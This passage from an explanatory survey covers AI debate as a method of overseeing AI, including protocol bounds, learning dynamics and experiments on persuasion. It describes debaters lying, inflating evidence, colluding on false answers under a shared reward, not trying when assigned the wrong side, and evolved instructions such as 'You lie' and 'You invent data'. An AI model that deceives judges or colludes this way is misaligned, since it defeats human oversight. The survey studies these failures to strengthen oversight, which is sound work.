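Each split gives Bob at least a $1/\rho$ chance of moving from one false claim to another, so one run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With a limit of $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ splits, this lower bound is 1/64. If every claim has 99 sub-claims, the full tree ends in $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims for people to judge.

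A 1/64 chance is too small for training. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it would push the bound $(a+2\varepsilon)/b$ above 1, so every answer could be false. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses a run, so the rules can repeat the debate and require her to win every run. After 293 runs, a false answer has at least a 99% chance of having lost one, and the bound falls to about 2%. People then make 293 judgments instead of 970,299. Alice answers 99 sub-claims in each of three rounds in each run, or about 87,000 in total. The doubly-efficient protocol would need only one human judgment for the same tree, but the debaters would have to work through all of it.

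If Alice must win every run, a single mistake can make her fail. An honest Alice who wrongly predicts people's verdict on 1% of the final claims loses at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. The rules could allow a few losses, but a false answer may lose as few as 1.6% of runs, and distinguishing that reliably from 1% takes thousands of runs. Li and colleagues avoid the issue by treating human judgment as an oracle with fixed answers, which Alice can predict correctly. A real judge would have to be very consistent for Alice to predict their verdicts this well.

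Their guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold in the worst case, meaning for every question and not just on average, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does. On a false answer, Bob's random checks win at least 99% of the time after 293 runs, so no other strategy could raise his chance of winning by more than one percentage point. He doesn't have to adapt to Alice, and he catches her just as often even if only she knows where the flaw is.

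Li and colleagues expect training this way to be much more stable and tractable than looking for a Stackelberg equilibrium. That is plausible, because Bob's best strategy no longer changes whenever Alice's does. However, they report no training experiments.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better without new assumptions. Any judge who asks only a few questions must almost always miss some set of questions that would reverse the conclusion. If people's answers to exactly those questions were different, the truth would change and the judge would rarely notice. A judge who wants to be wrong at most a share $e$ of the time therefore has to ask at least

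$$(1-2e)\,\rho^d$$

questions, even with the help of an honest Bob. With $\rho = 4$, three splits and $e = 5\%$, this is 58 questions. The protocol needs 191 to catch a false answer 95% of the time, so there is room for only a modest improvement.

The lower bound assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, that all the final questions are different, and that human judgment is a black box. A protocol that could inspect how people reach their judgments might avoid the bound, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgment could be read like a program's code. They also suggest that Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but leave open how.

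### True claims with fragile support

Both protocols aim for an answer that has a robust argument, which is a narrower target than the true answer. With a limit of 4, Alice must be able to cite at least 66 of the 99 papers. If only 60 support her claim, it is true, but she loses once Bob computes $\rho$.

Li and colleagues defend this restriction as natural, arguing that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on every piece of evidence when each piece rests on fuzzy human judgment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares stability to a common check in medicine and other sciences, in which researchers combining many studies leave out one at a time to see whether the result changes.

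This limitation seems acceptable for questions of this kind. If 50 out of 99 papers support a claim and readers misjudge even a few of them, nobody should be confident in either answer, so a debate that leaves the question unsettled reflects how weak the evidence is.

The defence is weaker when each step is individually reliable. A mathematical proof with a thousand necessary steps has $\rho = 1{,}000$, even if a careful reader is almost certain of every step, because $\rho$ depends only on how the steps combine, not on how likely people are to misjudge them. Many safety claims have the same form, such as the claim that a program has no security hole. Developers can raise the limit on $\rho$, but they must then run the debate more times. For a 99% chance of catching a false answer, one split at $\rho = 1{,}000$ takes about 4,600 runs, and three splits take 4.6 million even at $\rho = 100$.

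The limit can also make exaggeration the better strategy. Suppose again that 60 papers support Alice, and the debate consists of one split and one check. If she reports 60, she is certain to lose. If she claims 66, she is wrong about six, and Bob catches her only 9% of the time. To defend the false answer, she would have to say that at least 66 papers fail to support the claim, when only 39 do, and Bob would catch her 41% of the time. Her best choice is therefore to defend the true answer with inflated evidence. Honesty is a dominant strategy only where a sufficiently robust argument exists.

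More checks reduce Alice's incentive to inflate her case, and after twenty checks an inflated case survives only 15% of the time. But then she usually loses whichever answer she gives, so training gives her little reason to prefer the true one on such questions. Her answers will depend on what she learned elsewhere. A developer can safely conclude from a lost debate that the claim was not established, but the loss is not evidence that the claim is false.

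### Whether important questions have robust arguments

How much this limit matters in practice depends on how many important questions have only fragile arguments. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

Her reason was that safety had never been the hard part. A judge can always ignore every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also discards the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. In the dispute over RSA-2048, for example, Alice falsely claims that no range of numbers contains a prime factor. Her claim is a list of statements that must all be true, so she now loses if the list is long enough. But she would lose in the same way if the number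 really were prime.

Barnes saw two ways obfuscation might still be manageable. First, it might be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most of what debaters know has a compact and stable argument behind it. She mentioned a counterexample from Christiano, a model that has learned to translate a language without any examples of translation, and was unsure how common such cases are. She also allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one, which would let a judge trust some long and fragile arguments.

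Irving agreed with her, and the post itself says the paper does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI asked why the result shouldn't count for more, since many people who knew about obfuscation had not realised that it could be limited to cases where a true answer fails to win. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what people believed beforehand. The result gives anyone who feared that obfuscated lies would always win good reason to be more optimistic, but it shows little about how often honest experts can win.

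Barnes also wrote that stability trades off against length, and that what matters is how quickly a judge gets evidence about who is dishonest while exploring an argument. Li and colleagues later quantified this as $\rho^{-d}$ per run. Their lower bound supports her caution, because it implies that better rules alone cannot solve the problem of fragile arguments as long as human judgment remains a black box.

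The 2025 version of the paper proposed making arguments more robust by supporting each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence, so that a majority vote over them can be right even when some are wrong. This works against random mistakes, but a dishonest debater can concentrate the errors in one step. Suppose an argument has ten necessary steps and each step rests on a vote among five judgments. Alice needs three false judgments out of fifty to break one step, and checking one judgment at random finds a false one 6% of the time. With a single judgment for each step, the same check would find the false one 10% of the time. Voting therefore makes the argument slightly more sensitive by the measure that both protocols now use.

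Even against honest mistakes, voting helps only if the mistakes are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, analyzes what happens when they are correlated. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of a hundred pieces is almost never wrong. But if all the pieces rely on the same flawed source, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time, no matter how many pieces Alice adds. Spot checks cannot reveal the difference, because each piece looks equally reliable in both cases. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, any amount of evidence is worth at most about 100 independent pieces.

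The post credits the original paper with naming this problem, and the underlying statistics are standard. As a partial remedy, the post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and not relying on a vote when the estimate is too high. A patient adversary could defeat this by first building up a record of debates with low correlation.

Correlation does less harm in the random-check protocol if people can recognise the shared flaw. If all 66 papers rely on the same bad dataset, any paper Bob picks will expose it. If people can't recognise the flaw, every check passes and the false claim wins.

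Experiments could show how often robust arguments exist. Irving said that follow-up studies had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscation, and that UK AISI hoped to see more debates between people and more datasets built to test for it. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wanted researchers to ask whether these judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just more often than some baseline.

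Pfau suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue from what mathematicians find natural or clear. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in this case.

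## The case that the learning process determines the answer

The protocols in the last two sections change the rules so that honesty becomes a good strategy or even the best one. A fourth view of the gap is that a developer can conclude little from having good rules until somebody knows which strategies a learner actually reaches under them. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in 2018.

### How honesty can undo itself

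They worried about a cycle in which two honest debaters forget how to refute lies, and one of them then benefits from lying again. A small game with invented numbers reproduces this cycle. Alice can be honest or lie. Bob has limited capacity, which he can use either to refute lies or to build a case for his own answer. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob refutes lies | Bob builds his own case |
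|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 60% | 40% |
| Alice lies | 20% | 80% |

Suppose Alice starts out honest and Bob focuses on refuting lies. Bob has no lies to refute, so he does better by working on his own case, which cuts Alice's chance of winning from 60% to 40%. Alice can then raise it to 80% by lying. Bob goes back to refuting lies, her chance falls to 20%, and she becomes honest again. In the only equilibrium, Alice is honest 75% of the time, Bob focuses on refuting lies half the time, and each wins half the debates.

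One remedy is to have the debaters play against a pool of opponents from different stages of training. In this game, Bob has a reason to keep refuting lies as long as more than a quarter of the opponents he meets are liars. Irving and colleagues warn that a pool is not guaranteed to work, though it may not always be necessary. Later versions of AlphaGo dropped the pool that the first version used.

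They describe a related dilemma about debaters who try to manipulate the judge. Training is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct a sudden large defection. But debaters who never defect get no practice at correcting defection, so a system that is safe only because its debaters happen to be honest is probably not stable.

### Average play and the final model

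The usual way to analyse learners in a repeated game is to measure their *regret*. A player's external regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round, chosen in hindsight. If Alice plays $x_t$ and Bob plays $y_t$ in round $t$, and $u$ is Alice's reward, her regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(k, y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

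A learner is called *no-regret* if its total regret over $T$ rounds, divided by $T$, shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. In a zero-sum game, if two debaters each have average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from its average strategy, so their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to debate. If each statement is 1,000 bits long, the number of possible statements, $N$, is $2^{1000}$, too many for any algorithm to list. The paper therefore assumes an oracle that instantly finds the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. Even with an exact oracle, the regret of an efficient learner may grow with $\sqrt{N}$. But if the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before it chooses, total regret over $T$ rounds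 grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Ignoring constant factors, debaters with 1,000-bit statements would reach an average regret of 0.01 after about seven million rounds.

Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions. The best of three ways of adding noise led to more correct verdicts than debates without noise, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). The experiment did not train any model on these debates, so it does not test whether training converges.

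Most of the $2^{1000}$ possible statements are nonsense, and a learner should be able to ignore them. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that $r$ strategies are good, each of which earns more than any bad strategy, whatever the opponent does. The paper's learner keeps a list of strategies and adds best responses to it. A best response is always a good strategy, so the list stays short. The learner achieves low *swap regret*, a stricter measure of how much more it could have earned by replacing each strategy it used with some other one. The bound over $T$ rounds grows with $\sqrt{T r^3 \log r}$ and doesn't depend on $N$, the total number of strategies.

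Swap regret matters most if designers give up the zero-sum rule. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result that, in general games, players can meet the weaker equilibrium condition that low external regret guarantees while using only strategies that are always worse than some alternative.

The "good" strategies in this model are those that earn a high reward. Buzaglo and colleagues give grammatical sentences as an example, but a persuasive falsehood could also qualify. Assuming an oracle also leaves out the searches that obfuscated arguments make infeasible. Buzaglo and colleagues say the most important next step is to develop versions for large language models and test them in realistic settings.

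Even where these guarantees hold, they describe the average over all of training, whereas a developer normally releases the final model. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a large family of no-regret learners in zero-sum games and proved that, when the equilibrium mixes all the available strategies, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. The learners' regret still shrinks quickly, so one cannot tell from regret alone whether a system settles or cycles forever.

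In the small game above, for example, suppose both debaters start by choosing each option half the time, then continuously shift towards whichever option has earned more, using a standard rule called multiplicative weights. Alice's rate of honesty swings between 50% and 92% and never settles, though its average approaches the equilibrium value of 75%. Bob's rate of refutation swings between 26% and 74%. The developer therefore gets a different model depending on when training stops.

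To use the average, the developer would have to save many versions of the model and pick one at random for each question. Averaging their weights would not work, because averaging neural networks' weights does not average their behaviour.

According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises, a condition they call fairly restrictive. Debate may not meet that condition even if honesty always wins. Once Alice is always honest, Bob gains nothing from being able to refute lies, so many strategies for Bob may be compatible with equilibrium.

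Under other learning rules, the learner's latest strategy does converge to an equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method, for a large family of games, for turning a learner whose average strategy converges into one whose latest strategy does. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a method with this kind of convergence for language models trained by self-play on human preferences, along with improved performance. Cycling therefore comes from particular algorithms, and better ones may remove it. But these methods converge to the equilibrium of whatever game the designer sets up, so a model trained this way could still exploit the judge.

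The guarantee for average play can also fail. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that average play may not converge when the rewards vary periodically, even if the equilibrium stays fixed. The rewards in debate training might vary similarly if developers repeatedly retrain the model that stands in for the human judge.

### Learning from verdicts alone

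*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that this earlier work assumes the equilibrium answer is correct and never requires the debaters to learn how the judge decides. The paper says the study of debate should centre on learning. It argues that no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP problems, so an AI system's advantage over people will probably come from facts it has learned rather than from raw computing power.

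In the model, each round begins with a question whose true answer is 0 or 1. Alice proposes an answer, both debaters make arguments, and the judge announces the answer that the debate supports. The debaters know a list of rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge is using. They see only the judge's verdicts and never learn the true answers.

The true answer is defined as the one Alice could defend against every possible reply, so the ideal verdict is correct by assumption. Debaters who knew the judge's rule could always reach that verdict, and any mistakes therefore come from the learning process.

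In the simplest example, the judge asks the same question every round. Alice makes one of two arguments, and Bob then replies "0" or "1". One of Alice's arguments is decisive, meaning the judge announces the true answer whatever Bob says. If she makes the other, weak argument, the judge announces Bob's answer. Either answer could be true and either argument could be decisive, so there are four possible judges.

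Alice also has four combinations of answer and argument to try. She picks one at random, keeps it until she loses, then discards it for good. The combination of the true answer and the decisive argument never loses, so on average she loses at most 1.5 times before finding it. No strategy guarantees her a lower average.

Bob loses whenever the judge agrees with Alice's answer. If Alice makes the decisive argument for the true answer in every round, Bob loses every round whatever he does. All his strategies therefore have the same worst case, $T$ losses in $T$ rounds. Judged by their worst case, they are all optimal, including the strategy of repeating Alice's answer every time.

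The table shows the average number of false answers Alice proposes in 100 rounds with this agreeable Bob and with a Bob who always names the other answer.

| Alice's first combination | Bob always agrees | Bob always objects |
|---|---|---|
| True answer, decisive argument | 0 | 0 |
| True answer, weak argument | 0 | 1 |
| False answer, decisive argument | 34 | 1.5 |
| False answer, weak argument | 100 | 1.5 |
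| Average | 33.5 | 1 |

If Alice starts with the false answer and the weak argument, the agreeable Bob lets her win every round, so she never tries anything else. This happens with probability 1/4, so the theorem's lower bound is $T/4$ expected mistakes. The actual expected number is closer to $T/3$, because if Alice starts with the false answer and the decisive argument, she loses once and then has a one in three chance of switching to the weak argument for the same false answer. When Bob always objects, Lechner and colleagues bound the expected mistakes by Alice's expected losses, which are 1.5. She makes only one mistake on average because she sometimes loses with the true answer.

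They propose a different objective to rule out the agreeable Bob. A round is *irrefutable* if Alice has proposed the true answer and made arguments that no reply could defeat. Bob's regret is the number of rounds he loses minus the number of irrefutable rounds, so it counts only the losses he could have avoided. Unlike external regret, it compares Bob with a debater who knows the judge's rule. Alice's regret is her number of losses, since a debater who knew the rule would never lose in her place.

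Let $M$ be the number of false answers, $U$ the number of irrefutable rounds, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ the debaters' losses.

1. Alice's answer is true in every irrefutable round, so $M \le T - U$.
2. Exactly one debater loses each round, so $T = L_A + L_B$.
3. Together these give

$$M \le L_A + (L_B - U).$$

The number of mistakes is therefore at most the sum of the two regrets. In the example, the Bob who always objects has no regret, while the agreeable Bob can have a regret of 100 after 100 rounds.

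Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce the agreeable Bob. A debater rewarded for winning benefits from objecting to a weak argument, and will learn to do so if it tries objecting often enough. The theorem just rules out a guarantee based only on worst-case losses. The danger is greater if Bob never tries objecting, as in the exploration hacking that Buhl and colleagues worry about.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

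Minimising worst-case regret doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In another example, the questions are the natural numbers and one extra question, $e$. The judge always announces the true answer to $e$, whatever the debaters say, so one verdict is enough to learn it. Alice knows that the true answer for every number is 0. But to defend that answer against an opponent who objects, she must pick the right argument out of two, and the right one can differ from number to number.

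If every round brings a new number, Alice can only guess and loses half the time on average, so her worst-case regret is $T/2$ and no strategy can lower it. A careless Alice who also guesses at random whenever $e$ comes up has the same worst-case regret, so she counts as optimal too. If every question is $e$, she makes $T/2$ mistakes on average even though the judge tells her the answer in every round, while cooperating debaters would make at most one.

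This example shows that a debater can minimise worst-case regret and still learn badly. It does not show that opposition causes bad learning, although Lechner and colleagues describe it as a case in which opposed debaters cannot learn and cooperating ones can. An Alice who remembers the judge's first verdict on $e$ is also an opposed debater with the minimum worst-case regret of $T/2$, but she makes only half a mistake on average when every question is $e$.

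Lechner and colleagues find exactly how many mistakes the best deterministic strategy for cooperating debaters makes in the worst case, and they call this number the *debate learning dimension*, $d$. To calculate it, they draw a tree of every possible course of training, with branches for each answer and set of arguments the debaters might choose. After each choice, an imaginary adversary picks a verdict and the next question, but at least one judge on the list must fit all the verdicts so far. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. Because the debaters never see a true answer, they have to keep a separate count of past mistakes for every set of true answers that is still possible.

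### Wrong verdicts

The theory so far assumes the judge never makes a mistake. Lechner and colleagues also analyse training in which $k$ verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposedly true answer after each guess, $k$ wrong labels cause about $k$ mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. In debate, $k$ wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$.

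For example, suppose there are 40 possible arguments and one question. If the true answer is 1, a single key argument makes the judge announce 1, no matter which debater uses it. If the true answer is 0, the judge always announces 0. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per round and finish in 20 rounds. If they alternate between the two answers while testing, they make exactly 10 mistakes. If five verdicts are wrong and each one hides the judge's reaction to the key argument, the debaters may have to test every argument six times, which takes 120 rounds and results in 60 mistakes.

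Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor. They also give a strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average for any list of judges. It runs $4k$ copies of the best learner and proposes the answer most of them give. One copy, chosen at random, supplies the arguments and learns from the verdict, so each wrong verdict can mislead only one copy, and at least three quarters of the copies never receive one.

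Wrong verdicts can also leave training with no information. Suppose the true answer is the same for every question, and each debater has two arguments to choose from. For each question, one of the four pairs of arguments leads the judge to the false answer, and the debaters don't know which. If they choose their arguments at random, the judge gives the true answer 75% of the time. If they propose whichever answer the judge has given most often, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

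Suppose that in a third of rounds the judge announces the false answer regardless of the arguments. In the other two thirds, the judge announces the true answer 75% of the time, so the debaters hear it in exactly half of all rounds. They therefore can't learn from the verdicts which answer is true, and half of the answers they give are wrong. A learner who saw the answers directly, with a third of them wrong, could still find the true one by majority vote.

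The errors do this much damage because they all favour the false answer. If a third of the verdicts were reversed at random instead, the debaters would hear the true answer 58% of the time, and a majority vote would eventually identify it. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect that judges' random mistakes will average out over training but shared biases will not.

All these examples are constructed worst cases. The judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the debaters know exactly which rules the judge might use, and an adversary may choose the questions. Lechner and colleagues report no experiments and do not show that language models learn this way. A language model also starts debate training already knowing a lot about how people judge arguments, so it probably has far fewer possible judges to consider than the worst case allows. That knowledge would not prevent errors that consistently favour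 one answer.

### What cooperation gives up

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating debaters is promising and neglected. Their debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, and one of them, Bob, offers his objections in good faith. But counting mistakes requires the true answers, which the debaters never see. Developers who use debate because they cannot check the answers don't have them either, so they could not reward a model for achieving this goal.

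A shared reward also brings back the risk of collusion on consistent lies, which led Irving and colleagues to keep the game zero-sum.

If developers used the verdict as a shared reward, the debaters in the one-question example could settle on false answers. Suppose both earn a point whenever the judge accepts Alice's answer. If she begins with the false answer and the weak argument, and Bob agrees with her, both earn the maximum of 100 points in 100 rounds while every answer is false, so neither has any reason to change. Under the zero-sum rule, Bob would gain a point in each of those rounds by objecting.

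## Does greater skill at persuasion help true answers more than false ones?

Rewarding debaters for winning also rewards persuasiveness, which is useful for defending false answers as well as true ones. If greater skill helps true answers more, stronger debaters should bring the trained verdict closer to the ideal verdict, provided the ideal verdict is true. If skill helps both sides equally, stronger debaters produce no better verdicts than weak ones. If it helps false answers more, verdicts get worse as debaters improve.

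Irving and colleagues claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which implies that greater skill at persuasion should help true answers more than false ones. To test this idea, researchers often compare people with language models, rewrite the debaters' instructions, or have a model write several arguments and keep the best, rather than training models on debates.

### Win rate and the honest advantage

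A debater's *win rate* is how often the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters swap sides and argue again, and researchers average the results. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge picks the true answer when two copies of the same debater face each other.

Many studies convert win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A single rating hides the difference that matters here, so suppose each debater has two, $R_T$ for defending true answers and $R_F$ for defending false ones. The *honest advantage* is $R_T - R_F$, and judge accuracy is

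$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_T - R_F)/400}}.$$

The table compares a beginner with three stronger debaters, using invented ratings.

| Debater | Rating on true answers | Rating on false answers | Win rate against the beginner | Judge accuracy between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| Improved more on true answers | 350 | 150 | 73% | 76% |
| Improved equally on both | 300 | 200 | 74% | 64% |
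| Improved more on false answers | 250 | 250 | 76% | 50% |

All three stronger debaters beat the beginner about three times out of four. But judge accuracy rises with one, stays the same with another and falls to chance with the third. So we can't tell from a rising win rate whether debate is getting better at finding the truth.

Judge accuracy is also an imperfect guide to the answers a trained debater would give, because experimenters usually assign one debater the false answer, while a trained debater chooses which answer to defend. Suppose the true answer wins 60% of debates on four fifths of the questions and 40% on the rest. Judge accuracy is 56%, but a debater who always picks whichever answer is more likely to win gives the true answer 80% of the time. If the true answer instead wins 95% of debates on three fifths of the questions and 40% on the rest, judge accuracy rises to 73%,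 but the same debater gives the true answer 60% of the time. Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which avoids this problem.

### Stories the judge cannot read

The best-known positive results come from debates about a text that only the debaters can read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argue about science-fiction stories, using questions from QuALITY, a hard reading-comprehension dataset. The judge chose between two answers after seeing only the arguments and short verified quotes, which on average revealed 3.5% of the story.

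The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half of the time. They tested both methods with people and with GPT-4 as the experts, and the judges were always human.

| Experts | Judge accuracy in consultancy | Judge accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| People | 74% | 84% |

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, as the optimistic view predicts. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. In debate, the honest debater's advantage grew from about 220 Elo points to about 290.

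This is weak evidence about skill, because the difference between 78% and 84% is not statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from people in more than persuasiveness. It often repeated itself, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out important evidence. If better honest debaters prevented all of those wrong verdicts and dishonest debaters did not improve, accuracy would rise from 84% to about 91%. But Michael and colleagues expect dishonest debaters to improve too. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side, which a better debater may not be able to prevent.

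The result can also be applied to the earlier bound for debates in which both sides state an answer, $f \le 2\varepsilon/\delta$. An accuracy of 84% corresponds to a margin $\delta$ of 0.34, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at most 6% of answers would be false. But this calculation requires the margin to hold against every possible liar, and the experiment measured it only against the liars who took part.

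*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of hidden story and deliberately made them more persuasive. The main method was *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N arguments and keeps the one a judge model rates most convincing. As the debaters became more persuasive, weaker judges became more accurate. This result is the main empirical support for the view that greater skill at persuasion helps true answers more than false ones.

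Khan and colleagues advise developers to select debaters by Elo rating rather than judge accuracy, even though accuracy is the goal. Debaters assigned the wrong answer are much more likely to concede, which makes it easy for the judge to pick the right one. Accuracy then looks high even though nobody has tested whether the judge can resist a debater who argues hard for the wrong answer. Selecting for accuracy could therefore produce debaters who don't try when assigned the wrong answer.

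Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could often see as much as the debaters. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies. Debate beat consultancy when the experimenters chose which answer the adviser argued for. It consistently beat a judge answering alone only on tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

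A hidden text helps the honest side because it contains evidence for the true answer that the judge lacks and neither debater can fake, so the honest debater only has to find and quote it. It also lowers the baseline for comparison, because a judge who knows nothing about the story can only guess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the benefit of debate shrinks once the judge can read the passage. This suggests that some of the early gains came from giving the judge evidence, not from helping the judge tell good arguments from bad ones.

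### Strategies that evolve to win

Best-of-N improves one argument at a time, but in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the written instructions that tell a debater how to argue. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the instructions competed in a tournament on hidden QuALITY stories. The researchers then discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. After 20 generations, the researchers tested the best instructions on new questions.

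In one run, with the smallest model and ten questions, instructions with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy (correlation 0.89). This agrees with Khan and colleagues. However, the researchers bred one of the seven families to lose, with deliberately inept strategies such as incoherent arguments. Two incoherent debaters give the judge little useful information, so this family could account for some of the correlation even if skill made no difference among competent debaters.

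The families improved at different rates. In an example run with 100 questions, logical strategies led for most of the tournament, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The deceptive family started with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data". By the end, its instructions were to pose as the leading authority on the subject and claim that experts agree. The side with the true answer can use such tactics too, so deception can win more debates without making more false answers win. Still, a longer tournament might have continued to favour deception, and Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only objective.

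They also ran a cooperative version that rewarded pairs of debaters when the judge reached the right answer. With three practice questions and the smallest model, these pairs were 11.7 percentage points less accurate on new questions than on the practice ones, while the strategies selected for winning were 2.3 points more accurate on the new questions. The paper's headline figure of 13.9 points is the difference between these two gaps, so it does not show that persuasion raised accuracy by 13.9 points. For example, a strategy with 60% accuracy on both sets has no gap but is less accurate than one that falls from 80% to 70%. With 100 practice questions, the gaps were all under three points, and the cooperative version did slightly better for the middle-sized model.

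### Assigned and chosen sides

In most of these experiments, one side has to defend an answer it may not believe. This makes consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, look especially bad. Suppose a judge believes whatever the adviser says. If the adviser must defend the wrong answer half of the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If an honest adviser can choose which answer to defend and knows the right one for 80% of the questions, the same judge is right 80% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy can therefore look much larger when the adviser is assigned an answer than when it chooses one honestly.

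Assigning sides could also give honest debaters an artificial advantage if models argue badly for claims they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked four language models each question five times and then again in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

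Models won debates more often when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues say this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater without a debate, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. Those arguments should have scored worse if models could not argue well for views they reject.

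A simpler explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' views. Language models often have similar opinions about moral questions, and a judge that leans towards one answer will tend to pick it even if both sides argue equally well. The experiment also concerns whether debaters are sincere, which does not guarantee that they are right, and it cannot measure the judge's accuracy because the questions have no agreed answers.

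Before some debates, researchers described a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own and let the model choose its side. The models tended to pick the side the judge would like. Debate training rewards this choice, but it leads to the truth only if the judge already leans toward the truth or the opponent can change the judge's mind.

Speaking order mattered too. When one debater could read the other's latest argument before replying, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

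### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the strong model, can agree or disagree. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, then classifies the solution as correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the first model argues without a critic.

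The table shows how the judge's score changed when the researchers added the critic. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
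|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judges stopped checking once they had a critic.

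For debate to work, the critic has to know something the judge does not, as debaters do when only they can read the story. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so this advantage alone is not enough.

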